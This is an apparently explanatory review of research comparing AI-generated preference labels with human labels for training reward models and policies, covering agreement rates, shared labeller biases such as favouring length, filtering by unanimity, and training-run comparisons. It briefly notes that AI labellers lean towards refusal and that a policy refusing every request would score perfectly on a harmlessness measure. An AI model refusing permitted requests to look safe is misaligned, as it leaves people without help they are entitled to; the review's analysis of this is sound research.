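Three models released in late 2025 agreed with human raters on about 70% of response pairs and with one another on about 82%. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) measured this in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, using 27,734 pairs from three public collections of human choices. In LMArena, visitors to a website vote between two anonymous models. Community Alignment and PRISM come from participants who held conversations guided by their values. The researchers dropped prompts with an objectively correct answer, which left mostly advice, opinion and creative writing.

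| AI labeller | Agrees with people | Agrees with the other two models | Picks the second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 81.8% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.5% | 82.6% | 52.1% |

The order of the responses was random, and people picked the second one almost exactly half the time. Claude tends to favor the second response, which probably lowers its agreement with people somewhat.

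Whether 70% is a good score depends on how often two people agree with each other, which Wedgwood and colleagues don't report. Suppose that every pair has a majority view, and that each person and each model departs from it at some fixed rate. Two quite different situations then fit the published figures:

| | Noisy people | Biased models |
|---|---|---|
| A person matches the majority view | 75% | 90% |
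| A model matches the majority view | 90% | 75% |
| A person and a model agree | 70% | 70% |
| Two models agree | 82% | 82% |
| Two people agree | 62.5% | 82% |

If human judgments are noisy, all the errors can be independent. If the models are biased, independent errors would make two models agree on only 62.5% of pairs. Agreement of 82% would therefore require shared mistakes, with both models contradicting the majority on 16% of pairs rather than the roughly 6% expected from independent errors. A developer would be happy to train on labels from the first situation but should be wary of labels from the second. Because the majority view is usually unknown, several people must judge the same pairs to distinguish the two situations.

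People can disagree a lot even on questions that one might expect grammar rules to settle. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) asked four annotators to compare corrections of the same ungrammatical sentence and answer A, B or "difficult". Two annotators gave the same answer about half the time on one set of 50 pairs and 42% of the time on another. When annotators disagree this much, no labeller could agree with them 90% of the time.

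Agreement between models and people also depends on the task. Bavaresco (2025) describes JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of more than 70,000 items with human judgments. Models agreed well with people about instruction following, but their agreement was inconsistent elsewhere, sometimes within a single task. Having the model reason step by step before judging did not reliably improve agreement. A developer therefore can't assume that an agreement rate measured on one kind of prompt will hold for another.

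A model can also match the overall distribution of people's answers while getting individual items wrong. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* found this with ratings of paired code samples.

That paper (2026) measures disagreement among people as the average difference between every two raters of an item, and a model's disagreement as the distance between its rating and the raters' mean. The two scores are not quite comparable, because a mean lies closer to a typical rating than another single rating does. With many raters and roughly bell-shaped ratings, a model that behaved like one more expert would have a disagreement score about 30% lower than the experts'.

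### Two labellers with the same agreement rate

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 response pairs, people agree unanimously on the better answer, which is the longer one in 600 pairs and the shorter one in 400. Two AI labellers each disagree with people on 200 pairs, but one errs at random and the other errs only where the worse answer is longer.

| | Random errors | Length errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where the better answer is longer | 480 of 600 (80%) | 600 of 600 (100%) |
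| Correct where the better answer is shorter | 320 of 400 (80%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Overall agreement with people | 80% | 80% |

Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that rescales agreement so that chance agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, doesn't distinguish them either. Both score 0.6 if the answers are in random order.

A reward model fitted to the random labeller scores the better answer $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ higher than the worse one, whichever is longer. One fitted to the other labeller scores a good short answer and a bad long one equally, since $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, so the extra length offsets the whole difference in quality.

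If we tune a policy with $\beta = 0.25$, starting from a model that is equally likely to write a good short answer and a bad long one, the random labeller's reward makes the good answer $4^4 = 256$ times as likely as the bad one. The two stay equally likely under the other reward.

A developer can catch this by computing agreement separately for the two kinds of pair, but only after somebody has thought of checking length.

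### What models and people favour

Earlier comparisons, including one by Junlong Li and colleagues in 2024, tested features that researchers had picked in advance. Wedgwood and colleagues had an algorithm look for the features instead:

1. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild each difference from a few of 32 learned features.
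3. GPT-5.1 described each feature after reading the five pairs that showed it most strongly. A smaller model then tested the description on 100 other pairs, and 18 of the 32 descriptions passed.
4. For each feature, they fitted the probability that a given response wins as $\sigma(\alpha + \beta D + \gamma x)$. Here $D$ is 1 if that response shows the feature more than its rival and 0 if it shows it less, and $x$ is the difference in word count. (This $\beta$ is a regression weight and has nothing to do with the penalty in tuning.)

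The effect of a feature is the average change in the predicted win rate when $D$ goes from 0 to 1 and length stays the same. The clearest gaps between people and models were these:

| A response that... | Difference between models and people |
|---|---|
| fulfils an inappropriate or harmful request instead of refusing | Effect about 6 points lower for GPT-5.1 and Claude |
| directly fulfils a potentially sensitive request | Effect about 4 points lower for Claude; the others are close to people |
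| takes a personal stance without AI disclaimers | Claude alone disfavours it |
| stresses concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty | All three models favour it; people disfavour it |
| stresses growth and resilience over emotions and empathy | Everyone disfavours it, people by at least 7 points less |

These gaps look small, but they persist even in a large dataset. Swapping the two responses flips the feature, so a six-point gap in this measure equals a three-point gap in the probability of choosing the response. If people were evenly split, a labeller whose probability was three points lower would move the policy from 50% to 38.2% at a penalty of 0.25. A developer may well want that shift for harmful requests.

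The named features only partly account for the models' choices. Wedgwood and colleagues tested how well these features predicted each labeller's decisions, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The named features scored 0.61 to 0.66. Features from a network trained directly on the decisions scored 0.81 to 0.84, but most of them couldn't be described in words. The named features therefore miss more than half of the predictable part of the labellers' behaviour. The effects are also correlations, and the regression controls for length but doesn't otherwise separate a feature from others that tend to occur with it.

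In a second dataset of 10,418 pairs of Reddit comments, GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal comments on questions about academic life, while Reddit users tended to favour shorter and more casual ones. On legal questions, GPT-5.1 was more cautious than users, who were more likely to reward comments that suggested lawsuits or surveillance equipment. Users were also more likely to reward automated replies that pointed to outside resources, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured such replies.

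GPT-5.1 agreed with the Reddit users only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A coding mistake that swapped the two labels could explain this, because reversing every one of GPT-5.1's choices would give about 70% agreement, the same rate as on the main dataset. Wedgwood and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. However, a separate analysis of Reddit data also found that users favour informal comments, which suggests that at least the human labels are not reversed. Until somebody rechecks the labels, the Reddit gaps are weaker evidence than the main results.

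*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) is that separate analysis, and it introduced the method that Wedgwood and colleagues adapted. The researchers applied the method to seven preference datasets, without AI labels for comparison, and found that groups of people differ from one another at least as sharply as the models above differ from people. On LMArena, refusing a request lowers a response's win rate by 31 points, whereas in Anthropic's older dataset of crowdworker judgments, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers it by 14 points. LMArena voters strongly favour an informal tone, but PRISM participants disfavour it more than any other feature the researchers compared across datasets.

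An AI labeller that leans towards refusal will therefore agree well with Anthropic's crowdworkers and poorly with LMArena's voters. Wedgwood and colleagues measured their 70% agreement against a mix of three such groups, and a different mix would have given a different figure.

Movva and colleagues also left out questions with correct answers, so neither analysis shows whether people or models are better at noticing factual errors. The grammar study provides a hint: where its annotators reached a consensus about which correction was more grammatical, the AI label matched it in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 22 of 29 for fluency. Neither large analysis separately measures preference for responses that agree with the user's opinions. The closest result covers only people. Community Alignment participants favoured, by 12 points, answers that were optimistic and left out criticism, whereas Reddit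 users favoured a critical stance.

*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) estimated how much weight people and models give to factors such as fluency and length, and found that models' priorities are closer to people's when they judge text than when they write it. In a dataset where models both write and label the responses, the responses may therefore depart further from human preferences than the labels do.

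### The spread of opinion

Even a labeller that always picks the majority's choice does not record how large the majority was. In the Community Alignment data, answering in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers the win rate by 48 points, but when Movva and colleagues estimated the preference separately for each annotator, they found that about 18% prefer paragraphs.

AI labels tend to leave out minority judgments. Banerjee and colleagues' AI labeller matched its own majority verdict about nine times in ten, so asking one model the same question repeatedly yields little variety. Adding models from other companies is of limited help, because the three in Wedgwood and colleagues' study agreed with one another more often than with people.

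Studies of related tasks measure spread more directly. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) reviews studies in which models answer surveys in the role of particular people. In one study, on political attitudes, the simulated answers varied much less than those of real people with the same profile. In another, simulated and real answers correlated at 0.90 or above overall but at about 0.02 among political independents.

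Post-training may contribute to this uniformity. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what share of a group would find a comment toxic, and compared versions of the same model before and after post-training. Post-training cut the variance of the estimates roughly tenfold and generally increased their bias. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes outputs more random, improved accuracy only to a limited extent. These results concern survey answers and toxicity estimates, so they make it likely that preference labels are also uniform but don't test this directly.

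Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, try to use a model's variability to estimate where users disagree. They kept the original label $j$ on each training pair and had Llama 3 70B judge the pair ten more times, with random sampling. If $k$ of the $n = 10$ judgments favour the first response, the pair gets a margin

$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2},$$

which is 1 when the judgments are unanimous, 0.6 when they split eight to two and 0 when they split evenly. The reward model then trains on the loss

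$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big).$$

When the scores of two responses differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 if judgments of the pair are evenly split and 0.69 if they are unanimous. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart on pairs that look uncontroversial.

To test this, three annotators looked at 150 pairs and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The researchers averaged the estimates and correlated them with the reward model's predictions:

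| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | With the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Several acceptable answers (106) | 0.572 | 0.626 |
| One correct answer (44) | 0.802 | 0.799 |
| From datasets used in training (100) | 0.734 | 0.749 |
| From other datasets (50) | 0.377 | 0.488 |

The gains occur where the method should help, on prompts with several acceptable answers and on unfamiliar data, but they are uncertain. The largest, an increase in correlation from 0.472 to 0.658 on PRISM, is based on 25 pairs. With that sample size, a correlation of 0.47 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.73. The correlations are also measured against three people's guess about what the public prefers rather than a count of actual preferences.

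The margin $m$ does not depend on which response the ten judgments favoured, so if all ten contradict the original label, $m$ is 1 and training pushes harder towards that label. A soft label equal to the share of judgments favouring a response would avoid this problem, but it would add the model's biases to the training data along with its uncertainty. Padmakumar and colleagues note that the evidence is mixed on whether models capture differences of opinion better than individual annotators do, and that synthetic judgments may misrepresent some groups of users.

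### Keeping only unanimous labels

A simpler way to use disagreement is to discard the pairs on which AI labellers differ, as Ryu and colleagues did for their grammar data. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 each judged 8,093 pairs of corrections. All three agreed on 4,846 pairs (59.9%), and the researchers drew their 2,400 training pairs from these. To check the filter, the four annotators judged 50 pairs on which the models had agreed and 50 on which they had not. The researchers defined a consensus as agreement among at least three of the four annotators.

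| | Unanimous AI labels | Split AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| People reached a consensus | 31 of 50 (62%) | 19 of 50 (38%) |
| The AI label matched that consensus | 24 of 31 (77.4%) | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

The first row is fairly good evidence that pairs with unanimous labels are also clearer to people (p = 0.027). The second row is weaker evidence because the difference could easily be chance, with 95% intervals of about 60% to 89% for unanimous labels and 36% to 77% for split ones.

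The filter also keeps many pairs that one might expect it to remove. Of the 50 pairs on which the AI labellers were unanimous, people had no consensus on 19 and disagreed with the AI labellers by consensus on another seven. The unanimous AI label therefore matched a clear human preference on only 24 of the 50 pairs.

Shared errors are one likely reason. On a separate benchmark of human-judged corrections, the three labellers matched people on 76.0%, 80.5% and 75.5% of pairs. If their mistakes were independent, their unanimous verdicts would match people about 97.6% of the time. The actual figure was 83.1%, only 2.6 points above the best single labeller. Noise in the human labels accounts for some of the shortfall, but labellers that share a bias, such as the length bias in the earlier example, will also agree on the mistakes it causes.

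The filter also reduced coverage. It discarded 40% of the pairs, and if the human check is representative, people would have had a clear preference on 38% of those. That is about 15% of all the original pairs, or nearly three in ten of the pairs with a clear human preference. The remaining pairs over-represent easy comparisons, so the reward model has the least training data on difficult choices.

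Ryu and colleagues also checked for a shared bias towards fluent rewrites over minimal corrections. They found no sign of it, since people chose the rewrite 83.3% of the time and the AI labellers 66.7%. These percentages come from only 12 pairs, so they can rule out little beyond a very large bias towards rewrites.

### Human labels as the standard

All these comparisons treat human choices as the right answer, but individual raters are inconsistent, public datasets contain reversed labels, and raters sometimes make choices a developer would not want to copy. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena voters often chose toxic content over a correct refusal. They reversed the labels on 1,000 of the clearest cases and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original votes, and its performance on other tests, including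 mathematics and instruction following, did not fall. On those pairs, a labeller that disagreed with the voters would have produced better training data for a developer who cares about safety.

Amin and colleagues make a more statistical objection. If the target is the average view of a group, then one member's answer is also just an estimate of it, and a poor one. Let $f$ be the share of the group that would find a comment toxic. A single person answers yes or no, so as an estimate of $f$ the answer has a mean squared error of $f(1-f)$. A model that states a percentage has an error of $\mu^2 + V$, where $\mu$ is its bias and $V$ the variance of its answers. The model is the better estimator whenever

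$$\mu^2 + V < f(1-f).$$

Researchers asked people and several models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic. They checked each estimate against the average of ratings that at least 50 other people from that group had given the comment for themselves. A single GPT estimate was more accurate than a single human estimate for all three groups. For women, the group for which the researchers report this comparison in detail, a GPT estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

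This result is real, but the standard of comparison is low. If 60% of a group finds a comment toxic, one person's answer has an average squared error of 0.24. A model that always gives the same estimate for that comment does better if its estimate is within 49 percentage points of the true share. A model that matches the average of three to five raters has a typical error of 22 to 28 points on such a comment, which is larger than the 15-point discrepancy that nearly eliminated short answers in the earlier length example.

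The larger difficulty is that an AI labeller can judge each pair more accurately than one person would and still be less useful across a large dataset, because individual people's errors partly cancel over thousands of pairs while the AI labeller's consistent bias remains. The argument for AI labels is therefore strongest when a developer needs a verdict on a particular item and can afford only one or two raters. It gives much less support to replacing human labels across a large training set.

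Results also depend on the question the model is asked. Amin and colleagues asked models to estimate the share of a group that would hold a view, whereas developers usually ask AI labellers which response is better. The estimates often became more biased with reasoning turned on. In the reasoning traces, the models drifted from predicting what people would say to applying a definition of toxicity, which may explain the added bias. Many developers now have their AI labellers reason before choosing, which may carry the same risk.

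On a second dataset, with more than 100 safety ratings per conversation, the one model tested made steadily larger errors as the group became more specific, and its errors were generally larger for less common groups. People also outperformed most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Amin and colleagues advise against extending their result to political orientation, aesthetic taste or cultural values without separate validation, and preference pairs for general assistants involve all three.

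## Training runs that compare human labels with AI labels

The most direct way to compare human and AI labels is to train a policy on each set and ask people which policy they prefer. Lee and colleagues did this in 2023, and their experiment remains the main evidence that AI labels can substitute for human ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review from April 2026, still cites it for that claim.

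### The same pairs with two sets of labels

Lee and colleagues started with about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries and two sets of more than 40,000 pairs from Anthropic, one for helpful and one for harmless dialogue. People had already judged all these pairs, and the large version of PaLM 2 then labelled them too. The researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and tuned a policy against each with reinforcement learning. All the policies and reward models were PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest version in the study.

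Human evaluators ranked responses from the two policies and the starting model. They judged about 2,000 sets of responses across the study, with three evaluators for each set. For harmless dialogue, they rated each response separately as harmful or harmless, because many responses were equally safe and therefore hard to rank.

| Result, judged by people | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate over the starting model | 71% | 73% |
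| Summaries, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate over the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% |
| Harmless dialogue, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% |

In direct comparisons with the policy trained on human labels, the policy trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, and neither figure differs significantly from an even split. Its lead on harmlessness is significant, and the starting model's harmless rate was only 64%. But the harmless rate doesn't measure usefulness, so a policy that refused every request would score 100%.

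Both tuned policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model: 164 characters with AI labels and 161 with human labels, compared with 132. To adjust for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal lengths. The adjustment removes more than half of the advantage over the starting model for summaries, but very little for helpful dialogue. It hardly changes the comparison between AI and human labels, because both policies' outputs had lengthened by about the same amount.

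Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on the human and AI summary labels combined. The resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same test. The difference isn't significant, but there is no sign of a gain. That fits the theory, in which mixing the two kinds of label only dilutes the labeller's bias.

### How much a tie can hide

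The evaluation was too small to detect a modest difference. The Bradley-Terry model, applied to the win rates of 71% and 73%, predicts that the policy trained on AI labels would win 47.5% of head-to-head comparisons on summaries. Distinguishing that rate from 50% takes roughly 1,500 prompts judged once each, which is most of the evaluation that Lee and colleagues ran for all their comparisons.

A policy can also average a 50% win rate by winning on some prompts and losing on others. Suppose the policy trained on AI labels wins 54% of the time on four fifths of prompts and 34% on the rest. Its overall win rate is 50%, but users who send the remaining fifth would prefer the policy trained on human labels about two times out of three. When the researchers read the summaries, they noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the author's age, while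 the one trained on AI labels was sometimes less fluent and wrote run-on sentences. They also asked people to rank 70 examples blind on accuracy, coverage and coherence, and found no significant difference, but a sample that small could only have revealed a large one.

Strong tuning may also have made the policies more alike. The objective in this study weights the reward at 0.95 and the penalty at 0.05, equivalent to a $\beta$ of about 0.053 in the earlier formulas. In the length example, policies trained on quite different labels already looked nearly identical at a $\beta$ of 0.1. The nearly equal summary lengths fit this explanation, but it is only a possibility because real training may not reach the exact optimum.

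The runs also differed slightly in ways other than who supplied the labels. The AI labels were soft while the human labels were hard, and for summaries the two reward models started from different checkpoints. An off-the-shelf language model also helped choose the final version of every policy by judging candidates against the starting model, so an AI's preferences had some influence even on the policy trained on human labels.

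On one measure, human labels were clearly ahead. Lee and colleagues tested how often each reward model picked the response that people had preferred in held-out pairs:

| Task | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels | Lead of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% | 5.1 points |
| Helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 76.0% | 8.2 points |
| Harmless dialogue | 69.7% | 72.1% | 2.4 points |

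An eight-point gap in reward model accuracy on helpful dialogue produced no visible difference between the policies. This may be partly because the held-out labels came from the same annotators as the human training labels. A reward model could therefore gain accuracy by learning those annotators' habits, which the final evaluators may not have shared.

Another result from the same study suggests that this kind of accuracy is a poor guide to the final policy. The researchers labelled the summaries with two different prompts. A short prompt gave labels that agreed with people on 76.1% of pairs, and a detailed one that asked for reasoning gave 78.0%. The reward model trained on the short prompt's labels was the more accurate, at 77.9% against 74.2%. People nevertheless preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after the length adjustment. So changing the instructions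 to one AI labeller made more difference to people than replacing human labels with AI ones. (This is one pair of policies, and Lee and colleagues themselves warn against generalising from it.)

### How much of the gain comes from a stronger labeller

Most studies of AI feedback report how much the tuned model improves on its starting point. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) argues that such gains can come from a weak starting point. At the time, developers often fine-tuned a model on answers written by GPT-3.5 and then had the much stronger GPT-4 label its preference pairs. The preference stage might look effective only because it was the first to train the model on GPT-4's judgments.

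Their experiment separates the two roles as follows.

1. They take single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and fine-tune a base model on a teacher's answers to 10% of them. The teacher is GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude.
2. For each of the remaining prompts, they pair the teacher's answer with one from the fine-tuned model, and GPT-4 or Claude labels the better answer.
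3. They tune the model on these pairs with DPO.
4. For comparison, they fine-tune the same base model on the teacher's answers to all the prompts, with no preference data.
5. The model that labelled the pairs also judges the results, on 805 instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, against answers from an instruction-tuned GPT-3.

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, AI feedback could raise the win rate by more than ten percentage points. The exception was Llama 7B with GPT-4 feedback, which improved far less. But for every base model tested, a version that only imitated answers from GPT-4 or Claude did at least as well as the one tuned on feedback from the same source. When the same strong model wrote the demonstrations and labelled the pairs, preference tuning added little or nothing.

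Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a toy problem that has 100 possible responses. The teacher's responses cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Imitation learning gets 500,000 of the teacher's responses, while preference learning gets 500,000 pairs of the student's own responses with correct preference labels. Imitation earns the higher average reward because the student's pairs, though correctly labeled, contain almost no very good responses to reinforce.

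They also swapped the preference data of two base models, so that each learned from responses that the other had written:

| Policy | Responses from Llama 7B | Responses from Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the source of the responses moved the win rate by 2.6 points, which is close to the standard error of the difference, while changing the base model moved it by 23.5 points. An experiment on a single small policy may therefore be a poor guide to how the same change of labels would affect another model.

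Using GPT-4 as both labeller and judge should favour the models tuned on its preferences, which makes the success of plain imitation more striking. But GPT-4 may also favour answers that sound like its own, which imitation teaches a model to produce. The study included no human judges and no models trained on human labels, so it doesn't show which kind of label is better. Sharma and colleagues expect preference data to be more useful with human feedback, because people can often recognise a better answer than they would take the trouble to write.

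The critique applies to part of Lee and colleagues' result. Their starting model for summarization was trained on summaries by Reddit users. Evaluators preferred the tuned policies' summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 79% of the time with AI labels and 80% with human labels. The Reddit summaries left plenty of room for improvement, and either set of labels was good enough to improve on them. The large gains over the starting model are therefore weak evidence that the two sets of labels are interchangeable.

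The results for helpful dialogue fit the critique less well. In one run, Lee and colleagues used a copy of the starting model to score responses directly during training, so the labeller was no stronger than the model it was improving. People still preferred the tuned policy to the starting model 66% of the time. A stronger labeller can explain much of the gain in some experiments, but a model can improve without one.

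### Later experiments that change only the labels

Few experiments since 2023 have compared human and AI labels by changing only the labels on a fixed set of prompts and responses. Three come close. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, train a very small model on some human labels and have it label the remaining pairs. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, build on that design. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, prompt GPT-4o for labels, which is closer to what Lee and colleagues did. All three use DPO and have models judge the results.

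| Experiment | Pairs | AI labeller | Policy | Judge | AI labels compared with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and Li, dialogue | Part of a set of 100,000 | OPT-125M, trained on human labels | Seven models, 1.3B to 13B | Reward model; GPT-4 on 100 prompts | Level or better |
| Xu and colleagues, dialogue | 161,000 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-3B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4,000 prompts | Win rate over starting model 49.2%, against 51.0% |
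| Xu and colleagues, summaries | 93,000 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-3B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4,000 prompts | Win rate over starting model 59.2%, against 59.4% |
| Afzali and colleagues, dialogue | 70% of the dataset | OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on the other 30% | OPT-1.3B and Qwen-7B | Reward model | Better for harmlessness and overall, not for helpfulness |

The dialogue pairs in all three come from the Anthropic collection that Lee and colleagues used.

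Xu and colleagues' results show a tie on both tasks, since the larger gap between win rates is 1.8 points and the margin of error for such a gap, with 4,000 prompts, is about 2.2. Variation between training runs adds uncertainty. When *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) repeated its preference-tuning runs with three random seeds, win rates on one benchmark had standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.8 points.

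However, *RLTHF* reports a clear loss for AI labels on dialogue in its main comparison, with a win rate of 49.2% against 55.7% for human labels. Most of this gap comes from revisions to the human labels. The researchers trained a reward model on all the original human labels and then reversed every label that it contradicted, which was 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. Training on the revised labels raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% for dialogue and from 59.4% to 60.2% for summaries. The revised labels combine human judgment with a model's generalisation from it, so they are not purely human.

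Revising the human labels improved the dialogue policy by 4.7 points without any new human judgments, presumably because it removed inconsistent labels. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels did no better than the one trained on the unrevised human labels, and it did not beat its starting model. On this dataset, the AI labels matched noisy human labels but fell well short of the preferences that a model could extract from those human labels.

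Tao and Li's result looks stranger, because their labeller has only 125 million parameters and agrees with the human labels on just 60.6% of pairs. How bad that is depends on the noise in the human labels. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, put the agreement between human annotators of this data at about 63%. If every annotator departs from the majority view independently and at the same rate, each one matches it 75.5% of the time, since $0.755^2 + 0.245^2 = 0.63$. A labeller that agrees with single annotators on 60.6% of pairs then matches the majority with a probability $q$ that satisfies

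$$0.755\,q + 0.245\,(1-q) = 0.606,$$

which gives $q = 0.71$. The small model would be almost as reliable as one more annotator, provided that its mistakes are independent of people's. It had learned from human labels, too, so its success says more about spreading a limited number of human judgments over many pairs than about doing without them.

Tao and Li's measure of success also barely depends on correct labels, so it can't easily separate good labels from mediocre ones. An OPT-1.3B model scored about 2.2 on their reward model before any tuning, and 4.84 after training on all the small model's labels. When they trained only on the pairs where the small model's label was the opposite of the human one, the score still rose to 4.01, more than two thirds of the full gain. One likely reason is that training starts by imitating the chosen responses, and even a response that people rejected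 is usually a passable assistant reply.

Tao and Li offer another explanation, that people were often wrong on the disputed pairs. The reward model agreed with the small model on 44.3% of these pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with it on 46%. These figures suggest that many disputes were close calls, but both judges agreed with people slightly more often than not.

Afzali and colleagues also report that labels from a small model work better when the policy trains only on the most confident ones. In their dialogue experiments, training on the top 30% of AI labels by confidence gave better results than training on the complete set of human labels. This included helpfulness, where the full set of AI labels had not beaten the human labels. However, the comparison changes both the labeller and the selection of pairs. Training on human labels for the same 30% of pairs might also have improved results, and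 crediting the AI labels would require testing this.

Three details make their figures harder to interpret. First, the score is the share of prompts on which the tuned policy beats the fine-tuned starting model, but each policy starts by imitating the responses preferred in its own labels. If each policy is compared with its own starting model, the two scores have different baselines. Second, one of their datasets is UltraFeedback, whose original labels came from GPT-4, so that comparison is between two sets of AI labels. Third, each result comes from a single run.

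Other experiments vary the labeller but include no human labels. *AIR* (2025) compares Llama-3.1-70B with Qwen2.5-72B as labellers. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, have a language model write small scoring programs and report that a reward model trained on the programs' labels does better on the benchmark RewardBench than one trained on a proprietary model's labels. *Alignment Data Map* compares UltraFeedback's labels with automatic scores on the 1% of the data where the two are least consistent. It concludes that the automatic scores consistently train better models, although under one of its two tuning methods they produced a lower win rate on the benchmark MT-Bench, 28.1% against 30.9%. These comparisons can help a developer choose between AI labellers, but the labeller that performs better could still be further from human preferences.

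### When AI labels matched human ones

The evidence that AI labels can match human ones is strongest for summaries. Models trained on the two kinds of label tied when people judged them in 2023 and when Claude judged them in 2025, with different labellers, policies and tuning methods. A labeller can check a summary against its source text, and the criteria fit in a prompt. Lee and colleagues' labeller agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, compared with 73% to 77% agreement between human annotators. The comparison somewhat favours the labeller, because they kept only pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident. They also trained on a collection of Reddit users' preferences. Neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement over the starting model there after the length adjustment, so that tie is not evidence that AI labels are as good as human ones.

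The labeller has to be reasonably capable, but how capable is unclear. Xu and colleagues' win rate on summaries fell from 59.2% to 56.4% when GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-4o, leaving it three points below the win rate with the original human labels. Lee and colleagues saw less of a penalty. Labels from PaLM 2 Extra-Small agreed with people's only 62.7% of the time, yet evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68% of the time, against 71% with the large labeller. That difference narrowly missed significance, and both figures were 59% after the length adjustment.

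For dialogue, the outcome depends on how consistent the human labels are. In these experiments, AI labels did as well as ordinary crowdworker labels, usually one per pair, from annotators who often disagreed with one another. When Xu and colleagues removed much of the inconsistency from the human labels, AI labels did clearly worse. A developer who pays for several careful judgments of each pair may therefore see a larger advantage for human labels than the published ties suggest. The policies were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters where the papers give a size, and the tasks were easy for current models. None of the experiments covered the difficult work, at the limit of what models can do, for which developers still pay people.

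AI labels may also do worse when the target population differs from the people whose preferences shaped the labeller. Galatolo and Beloucif asked instruction-tuned models to label three datasets. Qwen 3 14B reproduced 89.9% of the labels in Nectar and 71.2% of those in UltraFeedback, both labelled by GPT-4. It reproduced only 47.2% of the crowdworkers' labels in the Anthropic data, slightly worse than guessing. PaLM 2's large version had reached about 70% on the Anthropic data, so the low score can't be a general limit for that dataset. Still, the results show how easily agreement between AIs can be mistaken for accuracy.

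They also compared the internal activations that a model produces for preferred and rejected responses in PRISM, a dataset whose participants come from many countries. The activations of Llama 3.2 1B separated the two kinds of response fairly clearly after pretraining, but much less clearly after standard alignment training. On the more conventional datasets, alignment training strengthened the separation. If activations are a fair guide to how a model would judge, the aligned models that developers normally use as labellers may have lost some of their ability to recognise less typical preferences. This evidence is indirect, since none of the training runs described here compared AI labels with labels from a population like PRISM's.

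## Experiments in which the mismatch is planted or simulated

Comparing models trained on human labels with models trained on AI labels can show that they differ, but seldom which feature of the labels caused the difference. Some researchers therefore create the mismatch themselves. They simulate the annotators, choose which model writes the data and which one judges the result, or give the labels a known bias, and then trace how the resulting error affects the tuned model.

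### Simulated annotators and label noise

In 2023, few academic groups could afford new human labels for every experiment. As a cheap substitute, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates 13 annotators by giving various prompts to three OpenAI models (GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older Davinci003). For training, the simulator also reverses 25% of the labels at random. The researchers compared its labels with those from crowdworkers and from a single GPT-4 prompt run without random sampling.

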